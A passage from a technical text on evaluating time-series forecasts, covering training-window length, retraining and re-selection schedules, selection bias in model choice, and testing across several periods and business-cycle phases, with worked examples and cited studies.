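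Eklund and colleagues propose switching models gradually after a very recent break. The forecaster tests for a break each time new data arrive. When she finds one, she keeps using the full-sample model until she has enough new data to fit a second model. She then moves the weight from the first model to the second in equal steps over a period she chose beforehand.

### Combining a long window with a short one

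Choosing one window forces every observation to count fully or not at all. Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, show that a forecaster can do better by averaging two forecasts, one from a growing window and one from a window that starts at the break. For the forecast of a mean from $t$ observations, their formula for the best weight on the growing window becomes

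$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{m(t-m)}{t}\cdot\dfrac{d^2}{s^2}}.$$

With $t = 100$, $m = 20$ and $d = 0.25$, the growing window gets a weight of one half. Each of the 20 new observations then has a weight of 0.03 and each of the 80 old ones a weight of 0.005. The expected squared error is 1.030, compared with 1.040 for the best single window. After the large shift, $d = 1$, the growing window gets a weight of 6% and the expected squared error is 1.048, just below the 1.050 from new data alone. Without any shift, the growing window gets all the weight.

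These figures again assume that the forecaster knows the break, so Clark and McCracken ran simulations in which she has to estimate it. They used 200 observations and started forecasting after the first 100. In one setting, a fairly large break occurred at observation 80, and they scored the first 40 forecasts. The combination's mean squared error was 7.2% below that of the growing window, compared with 6.9% for the estimated best single window and 5.9% for using only the data after the estimated break. With a smaller break, the three reductions were 2.3%, 2.2% and 0.9%. In both cases, the combination was only slightly more accurate than the estimated best single window.

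The same simulations show the risk of fixing a short window in advance. A sliding window of 20 observations reduced the error by 5.5% when the break came at observation 80, but increased it by 1.1% when the break came at observation 60. With the earlier break, the growing window contained more of the new data, so the short window had less bias to avoid. On a stable series in which each value depended strongly on the last, the same window raised the error by 20.2%.

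Clark and McCracken reduced this loss by pulling the short-window coefficients towards the full-sample ones, with the amount depending on how precise each set was. On stable series, the remaining loss was 0.3% or less, even with a window of 20. On series with breaks, the adjusted forecasts were on average at least as accurate as those from the growing window. For a forecaster who doesn't know whether her series has changed, this adjustment is probably more useful than the theoretically best combination, which depends on details of a break that may not exist.

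Eklund and colleagues consider a harder case, in which breaks keep coming. In their model, the mean moves with probability $p$ in each period, by a random amount with variance $\sigma_u^2$. A forecast from the mean of all $T$ observations then has an expected squared error that grows roughly as $Tp\sigma_u^2/3$, so a longer record makes it worse. For a sliding window, the corresponding term is $wp\sigma_u^2/3$. Balancing this against the estimation error $s^2/w$ gives a best length of about

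$$w = \sqrt{\frac{3s^2}{p\,\sigma_u^2}}.$$

If the mean moves once every 50 periods on average and a typical move is as large as the noise, the best window has only 12 observations. With $s = 1$, its expected squared error is 1.17, compared with 1.69 for a window of 100.

Averaging the forecasts from all window lengths reduces the growing term from $Tp\sigma_u^2/3$ to $7Tp\sigma_u^2/54$, a cut of about 60%, but the error still grows as the record gets longer. A suitable sliding window does better in this model, as does exponential weighting, which gives each observation slightly less weight than the next. This ranking depends on breaks continuing indefinitely. Eklund and colleagues simulated a wider range of cases and tested the methods on many British and American economic series. They found that averaging across windows often improved the forecasts and reduced accuracy little when changes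 were small or rare.

### Which past days to keep: weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have tested training windows extensively because their data change for known reasons. A weather centre runs a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. In a step called post-processing, a statistical model then uses past forecasts and the weather that followed to correct the systematic errors of these runs at each station. The errors differ between seasons and change when the centre upgrades its physical model or a station replaces its instruments.

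According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), machine-learning methods usually train on a long, fixed period, while the standard regression method slides a window over the most recent days. In *Remember the past* (2020), Lang, Lerch and colleagues tested whether those recent days are the best training data. They corrected temperature forecasts for 12 to 72 hours ahead at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland.

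The baseline was a sliding window of 40 days. One alternative added the 81 days centred on the same calendar date from each of up to four earlier years, for a total of up to 364 days. Another used four full years and let the coefficients vary smoothly with the season. Both alternatives reduced the error by a median of about 3% to 5%. The coefficients from the 40-day window jumped around from week to week, while those from several years followed a steady seasonal path.

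The test also covered a change to the forecasting model in March 2016, when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplied the forecasts, made the model's grid finer. This changed the height of the terrain in the model and therefore its temperature errors. Within six weeks, a 40-day window contained only data from the new model, while the longer windows still included data from the old model for years. Even so, the multi-year methods remained ahead at stations in the plains and foothills. At mountain stations they lost their advantage when the test began immediately after the change, but regained it when the training data covered both versions of the model.

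This result is a real example of the small-break case in the earlier table, because the change added some bias but the extra data removed more noise. Earlier research had found that this regression method slowly lost accuracy when the window grew beyond 45 days, presumably because the window then reached into a different season. Lang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking old data from the same season. The shop owner could similarly estimate the level of her sales from recent months and her Christmas peak from every December on record.

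The right window length also depends on what the model has to learn. For rainfall, *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that a sliding window of 720 days was at or near the best for two standard methods. Forecasting rain takes more data than forecasting temperature because many days are dry and extreme rain is rare. The paper's new method makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the relationship and needs even more data, so it was trained on all the available data, between 1,500 and 3,000 days depending on the station.

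A forecaster can also adapt the model to the window. In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026), the researchers trained a new neural network for each day of 2018 on the latest 40 days. They chose a smaller network than in their main experiments to avoid overfitting.

*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) tests methods that weight several temperature forecasts by their past accuracy. The error fell as the sliding window became longer. With a 500-day window, the weights adapted faster than with the full record, but still too slowly to respond to a run of about ten large errors from forecasts that were good on average.

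### Short series, long series and models that forget

Dropping data from a short series, such as a record of 60 months, often leaves too few observations for a seasonal model, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a growing window in such cases. Most practitioners prefer a growing window anyway, according to *The cost of ensembling*. That study kept all past data partly because some of its weekly sales series were short. A sliding window of 36 months cannot produce a forecast before month 36, so a forecaster who needs earlier forecasts can start with a growing window and let it slide once it reaches 36 months.

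Clark and McCracken observe that finance researchers tend to use sliding windows while macroeconomists tend to use growing ones, although both kinds of series undergo structural change. They suggest the reason may be that financial series are often much longer.

Some models discount old data by themselves. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts the next value as a weighted average of all past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor $1-\lambda$ with each step back in time. With $\lambda = 0.2$, all observations more than 20 steps old together carry about 1% of the weight ($0.8^{20}$). Extending the window from 40 to 100 observations then barely changes the forecast, unless the extra data lead the forecaster to a different $\lambda$. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the choice between a growing and a sliding window matters little for such models. With $\lambda = 0.05$, however,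 observations more than 20 steps old carry 36% of the weight.

Models without a built-in discount can give widely different results with growing and sliding windows. In the study of bond yields, the researchers forecast 15 business days ahead with both. The table gives the root mean squared error for the one-year yield, in percentage points.

| Method | Growing window | Sliding window of 1,044 days |
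|---|---|---|
| Mean of the training window | 3.50 | 1.53 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees, like XGBoost) | 0.143 | 0.162 |
| XGBoost | 0.152 | 0.166 |
| ARIMA (classical time series model) | 0.135 | 0.136 |

The window mean, the model from the derivation above, behaved as the formula predicts. Yields were far higher in the early 1980s than for most of the later record, so the average of all past data was a poor forecast. The tree models did better with the longer record. The choice of window made almost no difference to ARIMA, probably because it can work with changes in the yield, which makes the old level irrelevant. The choice of window cannot affect the persistence forecast, whose error of 0.136 was lower than that of either tree model.

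### Testing the window that the forecaster will use

The choice of training window can affect forecasts as much as the choice of model, so it is part of the method being tested. In the bond data, a researcher who tested the window mean with a sliding window and then used it with all past data would expect an error of 1.53 but get one closer to 3.50. If the shop owner plans to fit her model to the latest 36 months, she should use the latest 36 months at every origin in the test. If she plans to fit it to all past data, she should use a growing window in the test.

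A growing window cannot match deployment exactly because, as with a single early cut, the tested models have less data than the final one. This overstates the error on a stable series. If the series has changed, the bias from old data may be larger or smaller in the final model than it was during the test. A sliding window keeps the training length the same throughout, but the test still cannot show whether a new break is coming.

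Reporting only the best of several window lengths makes the method look more accurate than it is, as does reporting only the best of several cuts. Some statistical tests for comparing forecasts therefore allow for the choice of window. The owner can avoid the problem by treating the search for a length as part of the method. At each origin she picks the length using only data up to that origin, as in Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation, and then forecasts the following months. If the best length is 24 months at one origin and 48 at the next, she should keep both results in the average, since her choice for 2026 will be just as uncertain.

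## Updating, re-estimating and re-selecting the model between forecasts

Besides choosing a window, the forecaster has to decide how much of the model to renew each time the forecast origin moves. Updating feeds the model the new observations but leaves its coefficients unchanged. Recalibration, called retraining in machine learning, also re-estimates the coefficients. Re-selection reopens the choice of model and its settings.

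### The three steps in one small model

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level $\ell$ and uses it as the forecast for every future date. When a new value $y_t$ arrives, the level becomes

$$\ell_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{t-1}.$$

If the level is 100, the smoothing weight $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the new value is 110, updating the level gives 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 100 = 103. To recalibrate, the forecaster chooses $\lambda$ again, usually as the value that minimizes the squared one-step errors over all the data to date. She then recalculates the level from the first observation, because a different weight changes every earlier level too.

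To re-select, the forecaster asks whether the current method is still the right one. One alternative adds a trend. The version in the textbook chapter *Exponential Smoothing* has a level and a trend, each with its own weight. If the trend was 2 per period and its weight is 0.1, the same new value of 110 gives a level of 104.4 and a trend of 2.24, so the next forecast is 106.6 instead of 103.

The shop's simplified sales, 1,200 a month until June 2024 and 900 from July, show how recalibration can help. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.3, the forecast for the next month is 1,110 when made in July, 1,047 when made in August and still 935 when made in December. If the owner recalibrates, she finds in August that $\lambda = 1$ would have forecast that month perfectly, so she switches to it and forecasts 900 from then on. Real sales are noisy, and a weight of 1 would make the forecast follow every random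 movement, so the estimated weight would rise less. After a long stable history, it might hardly change.

Rob Hyndman's example in R-bloggers' *Variations on rolling forecasts* chooses the form of an ARIMA model from house sales up to the end of 1989, then re-estimates the coefficients every month while keeping that form. Changing one line of the code makes the program choose the form again each month as well. A researcher who relies on a function's defaults may not notice which kind of test she is running. For example, the R function documented in *predict rolling* updates its forecasts with new values but does not re-estimate the model unless the user sets how often it should.

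### Tashman's case for recalibration

Tashman recommends recalibrating the coefficients, along with moving the origin and using several test periods, to make tests on a single series more efficient and reliable. Recalibration probably helps because the whole result otherwise depends on coefficients fitted to one stretch of data. Suppose the owner starts after month 36, estimates $\lambda$ once and moves the origin twelve times. If one unusual month pushed her estimate up to 0.8, all twelve forecasts use 0.8. Moving the origin gives her new outcomes to compare with her forecasts, but they all test the same estimate.

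Recalibration gives her twelve estimates. With a growing window they all use the first 36 months of data, so they are far from independent, and she learns less than she would from twelve separate samples. But if the freak month loses influence as data accumulate, the test will show that too.

As with the training window, a forecaster should test the schedule she will use. If she plans to refit the model every January and only update it with new data during the year, she should do the same in the test. Refitting monthly in the test would give the model slightly more recent parameter estimates than it will have in use.

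### The cost of retraining

Recalibrating a model with one weight takes little computing time, and recalibrating larger models can also be practical, at least in daily use. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) recalibrates every model each day, and the slowest run took two minutes, against a practical limit of 30 minutes to an hour. Over a two-year test, however, daily recalibration takes about 24 hours in total at two minutes a run, compared with 37 minutes at three seconds a run.

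In machine learning, a common compromise is to give a model new data often but retrain it seldom. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) updates its models with new price data every day but refits them only every 14 days. Each refit produces eleven models, so the 257-day test needed 209 fits instead of the 2,827 that daily refitting would have required.

There are few agreed rules for choosing the schedule. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), most teams running machine-learning systems rely on habits such as retraining every night or when an alarm goes off. Retraining also takes time, during which the old model keeps making the forecasts. A realistic test should include that delay, just as it should include a delay in the shop's accounts.

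Re-estimating models on different schedules can also make a comparison harder to interpret. Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, re-estimated tree-based models of Canadian inflation every month but neural networks only every three months, because they took longer to train. Any difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model then partly reflects the schedule.

In *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025), a study of the German market for reserve power, weekly or monthly retraining changed revenue only marginally, and some models did worse. The researchers did not try daily retraining, which would have needed about 30 times the resources of monthly retraining. Their test period was one-seventh of the data, so retraining could add little to the data the models had already been trained on.

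### Zanotti's experiments on retraining frequency

The most detailed evidence concerns global models, which are fitted to many series at once, while a local model is fitted to one. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models on retail sales data from two competitions. The M5 data had 28,298 daily series from Walmart, and the VN1 data had 15,053 weekly series, mostly from American online sellers.

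Zanotti held back the last 364 days of daily data or 52 weeks of weekly data, moved the origin forward one step at a time, and forecast 28 days or 13 weeks ahead with a growing window. Only the retraining schedule varied. For daily data, the ten schedules ranged from retraining every 7 days to a single fit, and for weekly data they ranged from every week to a single fit. Coefficients stayed fixed between retrainings, and settings such as the size of a network never changed.

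The table shows five of the eight models that Zanotti ran on the daily data. The error is the root mean squared error divided by a typical in-sample error of a simple seasonal forecast.

| Model | Error, retrained weekly | Error, every 30 days | Error, fitted once | Computing hours, weekly | Computing hours, every 30 days | Computing hours, fitted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
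| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| CatBoost (also boosted trees) | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (simple neural network) | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

Retraining made almost no difference to these errors, and the differences between schedules were not statistically significant. Moving from weekly to monthly retraining cut computing time by about 70% for the tree models but only by 25% to 38% for the neural networks, probably because much of a network's computing time goes into producing the forecasts. For a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimated an average yearly cost of about $755,000 with weekly retraining, $380,000 with monthly and $270,000 with a single fit.

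On the weekly data, some models did better when retrained less. The error of NHITS, a neural network designed for long horizons, fell from 1.705 with weekly retraining to 1.451 with a single fit. But this dataset is weaker evidence, because several models forecast badly on every schedule. Linear regression had an error of about 7.5, five times that of the best networks. Two other networks had an error of 1.960 on all ten schedules, probably because they had settled on nearly the same fixed forecast, in which case retraining could not have helped them.

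Old coefficients worsened forecasts of a range of outcomes, which shops need to decide how much spare stock to keep, more than forecasts of a single number. On the daily data, the loss for range forecasts rose by up to about 5% when the model was fitted once instead of retrained weekly. On the weekly data, it rose by 9% for a random forest and by more than 12% for two of the networks. Zanotti therefore suggests retraining about once a month when the range matters, and less often when only a single number does.

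### Stability, and a comparison that mixes two things

Retraining can also change a forecast that the business has already acted on. Zanotti's follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measures how much the forecast for a given date changes from one origin to the next. It also adds 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, from areas such as finance and industry.

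Retraining less often made some models much steadier. On the Walmart data, the temporal convolutional network's score (lower is steadier) fell from 0.497 with weekly retraining to 0.086 with monthly retraining, and CatBoost's fell from 0.120 to 0.039. XGBoost's score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.073, and on the M4 data most models' scores stayed about the same.

The follow-up also includes two local methods, automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which gave very different results from the global models. On the M4 data, exponential smoothing had an error of 1.606 with weekly retraining, 2.035 with monthly retraining and 5.449 with a single fit. Zanotti concludes that global models inherently handle less frequent retraining better.

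The stability scores suggest another explanation. With a single fit, both local methods scored exactly 0.000, so their forecasts for a given date never changed during the year. Exponential smoothing changes its forecast whenever it receives a new value, as the move from 100 to 103 shows, so the local methods were apparently not updated between retrainings, while the global models received new inputs at every origin. With a single fit, the local forecasts for the last day of the test would then have used year-old data. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of old coefficients from the effect of old data, and most of the damage may come from old data.

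Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, separated these effects for local models. They distinguished a model's form, such as whether it includes a trend, from its parameters, and tested schemes ranging from renewing both at every review to renewing neither. On large sets of monthly and daily series, re-estimating some parameters while keeping the form gave similar or better accuracy with much less computation. This supports renewing local models less often too, as long as they still receive new data.

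Zanotti's results hold for models fitted to thousands of series at once, most of them retail sales with fairly stable demand. Zanotti notes that the experiments assume no major changes in the process and do not re-tune the settings. With so many series, another month of data changes the coefficients very little. The shop owner has one series of 60 months, and a new December is one of only five or six she can use to estimate the Christmas peak. Her series also has a structural break, and recalibrating a small model takes almost no computing time, so Tashman's advice suits her better than a retailer's schedule.

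When the process changes, a forecaster can retrain when a statistical detector signals a shift, instead of on fixed dates. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested this on series of processor and memory use from computer servers. The detector triggered about half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule, and accuracy improved for half of the series. Accuracy was much worse for one machine, where frequent retraining helped. The detector is part of the forecasting method, so the forecaster should run it at every origin of the test.

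### Choosing the method again for each horizon

Re-selecting the model requires a criterion, such as fit to past data, fit with a penalty for extra parameters, or accuracy on data the model has not seen. *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* compares such criteria for exponential smoothing on a large set of real series and finds that they often select different models.

Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding simulation*, proposed choosing a forecasting method for each horizon by its out-of-sample accuracy. The forecaster runs several methods over past origins and compares their errors at each horizon. She may end up with one method for next month and another for next year. Makridakis tested this on the 111 M-Competition series that all the entrants had forecast, and it beat the competition's best method by a large margin. These series had been public for years, so their known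 results may have influenced the design.

The best model can change with the forecast horizon, which is a good reason to treat horizons separately. In Agyekum's study of Canadian inflation, ARIMA had the lowest error one month ahead, 0.49 percentage points against 0.92 for XGBoost, but twelve months ahead its error was 3.32 against XGBoost's 0.94. It is plausible that XGBoost does better at the longer horizon, but the size of the gap is suspicious. Inflation climbed to 8.1% during the test, far above anything in the first training window, and tree models usually cannot follow such a rise, so later data may have leaked into the training.

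When a forecaster selects a separate method for each horizon, the evidence for longer horizons is always older, and with a short series there is less of it. Suppose the owner is choosing methods at the end of December 2024. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the latest one she can score was made in December 2023, and its outcome has only just arrived. For forecasts one month ahead, she can use origins up to November 2024.

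A good procedure for estimating error is not always the best one for choosing a model. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier comparisons of testing procedures had measured only how closely each procedure estimates a model's true loss. A procedure that overstates every model's error by 20% still ranks the models correctly, while one that is right on average but noisy may often pick the wrong model.

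### Why the winning score is too good

When a forecaster picks the method with the lowest past error, that error is a biased estimate of the method's future error. Suppose the owner tries ten methods that would each miss by 100 items on average in the long run. Chance variation in the test months gives each measured error a standard deviation of 10. If these variations are independent, the lowest of the ten measured errors will be about 85 on average. She will report an error of about 85, but the method she picks will still miss by 100 on average.

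In practice the gap is smaller because all the methods are tested on the same months, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two scores, the winner would appear to miss by about 92. The gap grows with more candidates. With a hundred methods and independent scores, the winner would appear to miss by about 75.

Forecasters can choose a model using one stretch of data, called the validation sample, and then evaluate it on a later stretch that played no part in the choice, called the test sample. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, where they used neural networks with 130 economic indicators as inputs to forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate.

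| Period | Role | Coefficients | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 to January 1980 | First training window | Estimated for the first time | – |
| February 1980 to December 1999 | Validation | Re-estimated every month | Compared, and the best chosen |
| January 2000 to December 2024 | Test | Re-estimated every month | Frozen |

The study splits the record into three parts, but the training window keeps growing through all of them. A forecast made in 2010 uses coefficients estimated from all the data since 1960, including the validation years and the first ten years of the test. Only the settings are fixed after 1999. They include the number of layers in the network, its width and the strength of a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Chi and colleagues tried several hundred combinations of settings, and they say the validation scores are not genuine out-of-sample results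 because they chose the settings to do well in the validation years.

Their figures show how much the winning scores shrank. They forecast seven quantiles of the change in unemployment. The 0.95 quantile, for example, is a value that the change should exceed only 5% of the time. They summarized the settings in a complexity index, from 0 for a forecast that ignores the indicators to 1 for the closest possible fit to past data. The table shows five of the quantiles and the complexity that did best in validation for each. The gain is the reduction in loss compared with the forecast that ignores the indicators.

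| Quantile | Complexity chosen | Gain in validation | Gain in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 19.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 19.9% | 17.4% |

The gain was smaller in the test period for all seven quantiles except 0.90. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but the two periods also differ in other ways, and the margins of error are wide. Chi and colleagues consider the two sets of results similar, and expect a small gap when there are few settings to choose from and no major structural change.

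Freezing the settings means the test evaluates only one choice, made at the end of 1999, much as a test without recalibration evaluates only one set of coefficients. It also leaves less data for testing. Chi and colleagues had 65 years of monthly figures, but if the shop owner gave two years to the first fit and one to validation, she would have only two left for the test.

A forecaster can instead re-select the model at every origin, as with the window length, using only errors already known by then. With a growing window, she can reuse each fit for later choices, because a method's fit to the first 30 months doesn't change. Suppose she compares five methods one month ahead, from twelve origins, and bases each choice on each method's previous twelve forecasts. Fitting every method once at each of 24 origins takes 120 fits, which cover both the choices and the test forecasts. Refitting for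 every choice would take 720 fits for the choices alone.

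## Why Tashman recommends several test periods

A forecaster can update her model at every origin and still test it only on one unusual stretch of history. For a single series, Tashman therefore recommends using several test periods, as well as moving the origin and recalibrating the coefficients. He lists the test periods separately, which suggests that he did not think a rolling origin was enough by itself.

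Forecasting competitions compare methods across many series. Tashman argues that their results would apply more widely if the organisers used precisely described groups of series, with similar series within each group and clear differences between groups.

### How later writers read the advice

Hewamalage and colleagues credit Tashman with requiring that a test give enough forecasts at every horizon and that its error measures be "insensitive to specific phases of business". A fixed origin can fail to meet both requirements. They present the rolling origin as the remedy, arguing that each new origin effectively creates another test period. This merges rolling origins with multiple test periods, which Tashman treated separately, and it is only partly right because neighbouring origins usually fall in the same phase of business.

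Cerqueira and colleagues read Tashman as recommending that forecasters repeat the whole procedure, including the split, the window and any updating of the model, in several test periods. They suggest choosing the periods at random or by business cycle, the alternation of economic expansions and recessions. They cite Fildes (1989), *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules*, for the business-cycle approach.

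Fildes used 263 series from a single organisation to compare two policies for a manufacturer that forecasts many series: using one method for all of them, or picking a method for each. Using one method did about as well at short lead times but worse at longer ones, where chance variation in the sample made the choice of method unreliable. Fildes concluded that a firm using one method must compare methods over a wide range of series "and across time". With that precaution, the policy was about as accurate as picking a method for each series, and simpler. Fildes's abstract does not mention business cycles, so the idea of one sub-sample per cycle is best treated as Cerqueira and colleagues' suggestion. Both rest on the point that the most accurate method in one period may not be the most accurate in another.

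### Why many origins inside one period are not enough

Suppose that a model's loss depends partly on the period in which the forecaster tests it. For forecast $t$ in period $k$, write the loss as

$$L_{kt} = \mu + a_k + u_{kt},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average loss that she wants to know, $a_k$ is an effect shared by all forecasts in the period, and $u_{kt}$ is noise in the single forecast. Let the period effects have variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the noise variance $\sigma_u^2$, all independent of one another. With $K$ periods and $n$ forecasts in each, the standard error of the average loss, its typical distance from $\mu$, is

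$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{Kn}}.$$

More forecasts inside a period reduce only the second term. The table uses $\sigma_a^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma_u^2 = 1$, so the period effect is small compared with the noise.

| Test | Forecasts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One period of 120 months | 120 | 0.22 |
| One period of 600 months | 600 | 0.20 |
| Two periods of 60 months | 120 | 0.17 |
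| Five periods of 12 months | 60 | 0.16 |
| Five periods of 24 months | 120 | 0.13 |
| Ten periods of 12 months | 120 | 0.11 |

In this example, five separate years give a more precise estimate than one ten-year period, even though they contain half as many forecasts. With a single period, the standard error cannot fall below 0.20, the standard deviation of the period effect, however many forecasts the period contains. An estimate from 120 forecasts in one period is about as precise as one from 22 forecasts in 22 different periods.

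The forecaster also cannot detect the problem from the losses in one test period. If she calculates a standard error from the scatter of her 120 losses, she gets $1/\sqrt{120} = 0.09$, less than half the true figure, because the period effect shifts all the losses by the same amount and adds nothing to their scatter.

With several test periods, a forecaster can measure how much a model's loss varies between periods. Suppose the average losses in five periods are 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.4. Their mean is 1.1 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{5} = 0.11$. The usual 95% interval for such a small sample is wide, from about 0.8 to 1.4, but it accounts for the variation between periods.

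The formula also assumes that the period effects are uncorrelated. Five consecutive two-year blocks from one long expansion probably share much of their effect. If the correlation between any two period effects is 0.5, the standard error for five periods of 24 months rises from 0.13 to 0.18. The shop's seven neighbouring origins, which all missed the months after the competitor arrived, are an extreme case of this correlation.

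### Many series can share one shock

Testing on thousands of series does not fully replace testing on several periods, because it averages out only the part of a period's effect that differs between series. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that an external shock such as COVID-19 can affect every series in a dataset at once.

Suppose that half of the period variance of 0.04 is common to all series and half is specific to each. With 1,000 series over the same 120 months, averaging removes nearly all the specific part and the noise, but the common part remains, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.02} = 0.14$. This is slightly larger than the standard error for a single series tested in five separate periods. Zanotti's experiment with 28,298 Walmart series has the same limit because all the forecasts cover one year. It measures very precisely how the schedules performed in that year, but provides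 much less evidence about other years.

Series that end at different dates are less exposed to this problem. Hewamalage and colleagues mention that the series in the M3 and M4 competitions do not line up in time, which spreads the tests over more of the calendar but risks leakage between series.

Tashman's advice on grouping series addresses a similar problem. If method A misses by 8% on monthly series and 14% on annual ones, while method B misses by 10% on both, the winner depends on the mix of series the organisers choose. With three monthly series for every annual one, A has the lower average error, at 9.5% against 10%. With equal numbers, B does, at 10% against 11%. A reader with monthly data learns more from the monthly results than from the overall average.

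Armstrong criticises the M-Competition because its organisers described the conditions of the data vaguely and, in some analyses, combined monthly, quarterly and annual errors. He and two colleagues have listed 28 conditions that can describe a series, and readers can use such descriptions to find the results closest to their own problems. *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* found that picking a method for each series works best within specific sub-populations of the data, which is also a practical reason to group series.

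### How the share of recessions can reverse a ranking

The same arithmetic applies to phases of the business cycle. Suppose that model A has an average squared error of 1.0 in expansions and 6.0 in recessions, while model B has 1.2 and 3.0. If a share $p$ of the test months falls in recessions, the overall errors are

$$\text{A: } 1.0 + 5.0p, \qquad \text{B: } 1.2 + 1.8p.$$

They are equal when $3.2p = 0.2$, which gives $p = 6.25\%$. Above that share B is more accurate on average.

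The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) keeps the standard chronology of American recessions. In its *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, the average contraction between 1945 and 2020 lasted 10.3 months and the average expansion 64.2 months. Recessions therefore took up 13.8% of the time, more than twice the break-even share. The table applies the two models' errors to several periods in the record.

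| Months tested | Share in recession | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 21.7% | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| 2010–2019 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2016–2025 | 1.7% | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| Average cycle, 1945–2020 | 13.8% | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| Average cycle, 1854–1919 | 44.8% | 3.24 | 2.01 |

Someone who tests on the 2010s will choose A and someone who tests on the 2000s will choose B, though each has 120 months of data and may have done everything else correctly. A test on the last ten years also favours A, because the most recent cycle in the later copy of NBER's table is still that of 2020, whose recession lasted two months.

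If the forecaster could use A in expansions and B in recessions, her average error over the post-war cycle would be 1.28, lower than either model's. But she would need to know the phase of the cycle when she makes the forecast, and she usually doesn't.

Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, shows algebraically that a model's errors can vary like this even if the relationships in the economy stay the same. Let the outcome be $\beta x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is a predictor that the model leaves out and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the model always forecasts zero, its expected squared error is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_x^2$. With $\beta = 1$ and a noise variance of 1 in both cases, the error is 1.2 when the predictor's variance is 0.2 and 3.0 when it is 2, which are the two errors of model B. Rossi also gives cases in which the coefficients change but accuracy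 does not. A forecaster who wants to know whether accuracy is stable should therefore look at the errors over time, and not just test the coefficients for breaks.

### Evidence that accuracy depends on the phase

Models A and B are invented, but real forecasts differ between phases by similar amounts. Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, argues that some periods are easier to forecast than others. Once a recession has clearly ended, it is fairly safe to predict that the recovery will continue for some months, but predicting when a mature expansion will end is much harder.

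Zarnowitz took the median of quarterly forecasts one year ahead from five widely used American sources and sorted the errors by NBER business-cycle phase. The 56 quarters run from 1971 to early 1985. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Forecast | Expansions (44 quarters) | Contractions (12 quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output in current prices | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Growth of real output | 1.2 | 3.0 |
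| Inflation | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 1.0 |

These forecasts were published before the event, so no one could have tuned them to the outcomes. All four are worse in contractions. The real growth forecasts were on average 2.9 points too high in contractions and 0.4 points too low in expansions. Over all 56 quarters, they were on average 0.3 points too high, which makes the bias look small.

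The evidence is limited because the twelve contraction quarters come from only three recessions, and the phase does not account for all of the variation. Zarnowitz also cut the record into four equal parts, which had real-growth errors of 1.1, 1.8, 1.2 and 2.4. The last part contains five of the twelve contraction quarters, so its large error fits the pattern. But the second part has a larger error than the first, even though it has two contraction quarters and the first has three. Zarnowitz suggests that shocks do the most damage when an expansion has already built up strains, such as rising costs and shortages. He also suggests that forecasters have a motive to avoid predicting a downturn too early, since such forecasts are unpopular and can be damaging.

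A raw error also reflects how hard the period was to forecast. Annual forecasts of real growth missed by an average of 1.2 points in both 1959–67 and 1969–76. A simple rule that used the average growth of the previous four years missed by 1.7 points in the earlier period and 3.6 in the later one. The forecasters' error therefore fell from 0.7 to 0.3 times the rule's error, a change that the raw errors alone don't show.

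Stock returns show the opposite pattern and are more predictable in recessions. Henkel, Martin and Nardari (2008), in *Time-Varying Short-Horizon Predictability*, related monthly returns to the dividend yield and several measures of interest rates. In US data from 1953 to 2005, the adjusted R² was about 16% in recessions and below 2% in expansions. They found the same pattern in every G7 country except Germany.

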